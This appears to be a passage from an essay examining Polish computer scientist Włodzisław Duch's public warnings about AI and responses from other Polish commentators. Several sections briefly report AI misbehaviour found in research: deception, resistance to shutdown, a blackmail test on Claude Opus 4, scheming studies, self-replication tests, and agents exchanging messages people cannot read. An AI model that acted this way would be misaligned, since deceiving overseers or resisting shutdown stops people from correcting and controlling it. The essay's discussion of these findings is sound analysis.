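Some of Duch's language barely changed. The title of his August 2023 *Didaskalia* interview referred to a turning point in human history, and in December 2025 he told scientists in Warsaw that humanity was at "the turning point of human history". The phrase "waking machines", from July 2025, comes from the title of an episode of *This is IT*, a series that two years earlier had carried the claim that AI was already conscious.

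The robots from the films returned in his talks, but under human command. A slide from December 2025 titled "AI Controlled Robot Army" describes a shift towards cheap remote-controlled or autonomous weapons. This warning is about war and the people who wage it, so it is compatible with what he told Gazeta Wyborcza. In the same talk he cited a philosophy paper by Goldstein and Lederman, who argue that ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, though it may pick up other desires during a conversation.

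Duch seems to have changed his mind about how existing systems behave. In May 2024 he described autonomous agents without suggesting that they might resist the people in charge of them. From early 2025 he treated deception and resistance to shutdown as behaviour that researchers had already observed. The experiments of December 2024 are the most likely reason. They were good grounds for more concern, though "instinct" is too strong a word.

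Duch remained enthusiastic about AI after his warnings changed. In May 2026, at a symposium in Bydgoszcz on AI in medicine, he stated the aim on a slide about huge investments as "create helpful agents, but stay in control".

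## His appeal to Poland to act, and what other Polish commentators say

American and Chinese companies build most of the agents that Duch wants people to keep under control, and Poland has little influence over how they build them. His appeals to Polish politicians and institutions seem to be mostly about another danger, that the country will react too slowly and fall behind.

### A call to wake up

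In October 2024 Polskie Radio 24 ran its interview with Duch under the headline "AI is already everywhere: Prof. Duch appeals to politicians to wake up". The station's editors may have chosen those words, but the title of his own article, *AI – High Time for a Wake-Up Call!* (Duch, 2025), uses the same image. The article appeared in *Academia*, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, in an issue on the social responsibility of science.

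In March 2026 the news site i.pl used the headline "Poland in the age of AI. There is a chance, but the world will not wait", which presents the call to wake up as being about a chance that is slipping away rather than a threat. Another of his pieces, from August 2025, has the neutral title "5 filarów AI" ("Five pillars of AI"). Headlines are weak evidence of what he asked for, and his lectures and policy papers are a better guide.

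At a meeting at Gdańsk University of Technology in May 2024 about AI's role in creating a "metropolis of knowledge", Duch quoted the Red Queen's remark to Alice that one must run as fast as one can to stay in the same place. He then asked, "Are we really running?" A few slides later, to illustrate the competition, he wrote that the American company Meta had 600,000 H100 cards, the Nvidia chips that companies then used to train large models. This was slightly off, because Meta had announced that it would have 350,000 of these cards by the end of 2024, and 600,000 was its estimate of its total computing power measured in H100s. Even the lower figure is about 800 times the 440 chips of the same generation in Helios, the Kraków supercomputer on which a Polish team trained its language model Bielik.

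Poland can't close a gap like that by moving faster, and Duch's older advice to the authorities was mostly about people. In *Uwagi do strategicznego programu sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce* ("Comments on the strategic programme for artificial intelligence in Poland"), probably written in 2018, he reminded officials that the first expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by following rules, grew out of close work with doctors, chemists and geologists. In an undated statement, *Good education is key to the success of every strategy*, Duch reasons that education should come first because medical diagnosis, satellite image analysis and self-driving cars all require software that is hard to build, since it must recognise what is in front of it and then reason about it.

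Duch is a professor, so he has a personal interest in asking the state for better education, and the subtitle of his comments on the strategic programme lists machine learning, cognitive informatics and neurocognitive technologies, which are his own fields. His advice may still be right. By 2025, when he co-wrote the white paper on AI in schools, his concern had widened from future engineers to every pupil.

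### Running and staying in control

In these appeals, Duch puts more weight on Poland falling behind than on what AI might do by itself. He described a similar fear in Warsaw in December 2025, that people will turn against AI "and others will enslave us". This is an argument against opting out, and it would also count against slowing down alone.

His warnings about loss of control, however, are a reason for all countries and companies to slow down together. If each one races because the others do, nobody has time to check whether the systems are safe. Duch asks for both development and control in his May 2026 formula, "create helpful agents, but stay in control", but he does not say which should give way when they conflict.

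For Poland the conflict is smaller than it looks. A hospital in Toruń that uses a language model to summarise patients' records does not bring superintelligence closer, and a team with a few hundred chips hardly does either. Poland also has a vote on the European Union's rules. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks these create. A government whose officials understand the technology could argue more effectively for either stricter or looser rules. This is probably the best argument for Duch's appeal, since it does not depend on sharing his enthusiasm.

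### The debate of 30 November 2026

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Patrycjusz Wyżga invited Duch and Remigiusz Kinas, a programmer and AI researcher who works on Bielik, to the programme *Teraz WP*. The theme was science, and WP Tech asked in its announcement whether research still makes sense without advanced models.

In WP Tech's *To już cztery lata. Tak długo jest z nami ChatGPT* (2026), Duch said that "everything" had changed in four years. He dated the great leap forward to two years earlier, when he said ChatGPT was an association machine that had read an enormous amount and could work out from huge sets of coefficients how things relate to other contexts. Researchers had tried for years to do this with symbols and rules, and had failed. The date is slightly puzzling, because this description also fits the ChatGPT of 2022. He may have meant the models that write out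 their reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

Wyżga also asked whether AI now exceeds the limits of the human mind. Duch replied that it had done so "already in Kasparov's time" (WP Tech, *Przekracza granice ludzkiego umysłu?*, 2026). He said that chess used to be the measure of intelligence, and that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to a machine slower than Duch's phone.

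That machine was IBM's Deep Blue, which won a six-game match in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. Duch's comparison with his phone is right for ordinary arithmetic but not for chess, because Deep Blue's 480 specially built chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second, far more than a phone can. Programs on phones now play better because they evaluate each position better, which supports Duch's broader view that method can matter more than raw computing power.

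The example is less convincing as an answer to Wyżga's question. Deep Blue could only play chess, and people responded to its victory by deciding that chess was a poor measure of intelligence. Duch would probably say that they have kept changing the measure ever since. In *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI* ("What we can learn about the brain from AI models"), for the Polish Academy of Sciences' Brain Week, Duch (2026) traced AI's progress from chess to Go and then to language, which programs mastered well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He concluded that a brain needs its great complexity to keep a body alive, and that a mind does not require it.

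The sequence is better evidence than the single match because it shows machines passing people in one field after another, but a politician still can't tell from it when to act. If AI passed the human limit in 1997 and daily life continued, a listener might decide there is no hurry.

Six weeks before the debate, the same programme considered whether AI could escape human control. Its editors put a reassuring quotation, "It will never catch up with us", in the headline of WP Tech's *AI wymyka się spod kontroli?* (October 2026). Both this claim and Duch's remark depend on which abilities one measures. AI surpassed people at chess long ago but still does some things badly. Neither fact shows whether people could stop a system that acted to keep itself running.

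### What Kinas added

Kinas also spoke of "huge progress" over the four years. In WP Tech's *Cztery lata rozwoju AI* (2026), he attributed it to the amount and preparation of data and to changes in the models' architecture, including many small optimisations. This is mildly encouraging for Poland, since a small team can get good data and find clever optimisations more easily than it can get hundreds of thousands of chips.

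Kinas was less encouraging when Wyżga asked who makes the most discoveries today. He replied, "Companies that have the technology", and added, in WP Tech's *Kto dzisiaj robi najwięcej odkryć?* (2026), that this shows what the currency of the 21st and 22nd centuries will be, "tokens or technology". Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and companies charge for their models by the token. If Kinas is right, a Polish university that wants to make discoveries will have to buy tokens from a foreign company or own a good enough model. This is the risk that Duch's list of eight calls entrenched power. Kinas described it as a matter of resources, which gives the appeal to wake up a more specific purpose than most of Duch's titles do.

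The exchange closest to the topic of loss of control began when Wyżga said that observers had caught agents talking to one another in a language people do not understand. Kinas answered, in WP Tech's *Rozmawiają własnym językiem?* (2026) ("Do they talk in their own language?"), that no natural language is involved, that the model "simply multiplies matrices inside", and that people have no access to this process at all.

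A matrix is a grid of numbers. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, multiplies the list by a series of matrices, with some other operations in between, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Every model does this, even when it isn't exchanging messages with another agent, so this process can't by itself explain a private language between agents. Most agents send each other ordinary text that a person can read, but the text can drift away from normal language. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two programs to bargain with each other, and the messages turned into broken English because the training rewarded good deals and not readable sentences. The researchers could see this and correct it.

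Agents that pass one another their internal numbers instead of words are a harder case. Kinas's description fits them, but "no access at all" is an overstatement, because researchers did read a network's internal activity in the Othello experiment that Duch likes to cite. Reading a large agent's plans, though, is much more difficult than reading a board of 64 squares. Kinas's explanation makes the story about secret languages and the headline about bots on Duch's March 2026 interview somewhat less mysterious, but it doesn't make the agents any easier to supervise.

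### Is it marketing?

In September 2026 naTemat.pl put similar questions to Marcin Marciniak, dean of the Faculty of Mathematics, Physics and Informatics at the University of Gdańsk, in *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?"). It asked him what agents gossip about and whether people still control them. The headline gives his answer as "Let's not exaggerate" and adds that there is a lot of marketing in this. Marciniak said that warnings about AI's destructive power usually appear just when a company is announcing a new language model.

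He is right about the timing of some of the evidence that worries Duch. Anthropic published the blackmail test on the day it released Claude Opus 4, and Meinke and colleagues published their study of scheming within a day or so of the full release of OpenAI's o1. But companies and outside testers examine a new model before its release and publish the results along with it, so alarming results and new products appear together even if nobody plans it. A company may also benefit from seeming to have a powerful model, but few customers would want one that might blackmail them.

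Duch could also point to evidence from people with no new model to sell, such as Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, who ran the self-replication tests on other organisations' models. Marciniak's suspicion is more useful against claims about abilities. A reader who shared it would have asked what ASI-Arch's developers stood to gain from the grand description of their system that Duch repeated.

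### Harms that are already here

Piotr Durka, a physicist at the University of Warsaw who studies the brain's electrical activity, appeared with Duch at the Copernicus Festival in May 2025. In a 2025 article for physicists, Durka objects to talk of an "AI apocalypse" because it hides the harm AI does now.

Durka (2025), in *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* ("Artificial intelligences and biological brains"), starts with an example much simpler than ChatGPT, a bank predicting who will repay a loan. The bank plots its past customers as points, green for those who repaid and red for those who did not. A standard formula, linear discriminant analysis, draws the line that best separates the two groups, and the bank judges new applicants by which side of the line they fall on. The quality of the prediction depends only on the amount and quality of the data. Durka notes that if the bank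 occasionally adds recent loans and recalculates the line, the system meets the condition of adapting after deployment, a phrase that also appears in the EU's legal definition of AI, even though the formula dates from the 1930s.

Such a system has no goals to hide and will never resist being switched off. It can still refuse a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, and if the bank's old records are skewed against people from one district, the line will be skewed too. The eight risks Duch teaches don't include everyday unfair decisions like these, so Durka's complaint applies to that list in this respect. But Duch doesn't talk only about the apocalypse, as he also warns about other present harms, such as disinformation and dependence.

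Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether frightening talk about AI draws attention away from such harms. In their 2025 study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as an existential risk. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. The study covers only what people think shortly after reading a headline. Durka's objection has more force for a ministry with a fixed budget, which may well have to choose between addressing immediate harms and preparing for catastrophe.

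Przemysław Biecek's warning also concerns the present. He describes chatbots whose answers look correct whether or not they are. Durka's bank could draw its line on paper and show it to a rejected customer, but nobody can do that for a chatbot's answers. Biecek is known for work on explaining models' decisions. One method in the textbook he wrote with Tomasz Burzykowski is to change a single fact about a case, such as an applicant's age, and see how the prediction changes. This works well for loans but much less well for chatbots, because their input is a whole conversation.

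Duch would agree with Biecek about the errors, but he leaves most of the checking to the user. Persuasive design makes that checking less reliable, so Biecek's concern is a reason to demand more of developers. Duch's other remedy, having the model consult documents before it answers, gives developers some of the work.

### Growiec and the case for not building it

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, considers superintelligence an extreme danger. He and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare futures that range from great abundance to extinction, and ask how much a rational person would pay to avoid the worst. Even when extinction is unlikely, the amount is far more than the world now spends on AI safety. In some cases, the person would prefer that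 nobody develop such AI.

The reasoning is that extra income matters less to people as they grow richer, while extinction takes away everything they have and everything their descendants would have had. The strength of the conclusion depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists disagree about, and on whether spending on safety would make AI safer.

Duch gives no probability of catastrophe, but on this argument he wouldn't need a precise one to justify asking the Polish government for safety research. He thinks controlling AI will require new ideas, and working on those takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. But Growiec and Prettner also allow that the answer may be for everybody to stop racing to develop advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with the Red Queen comparison.
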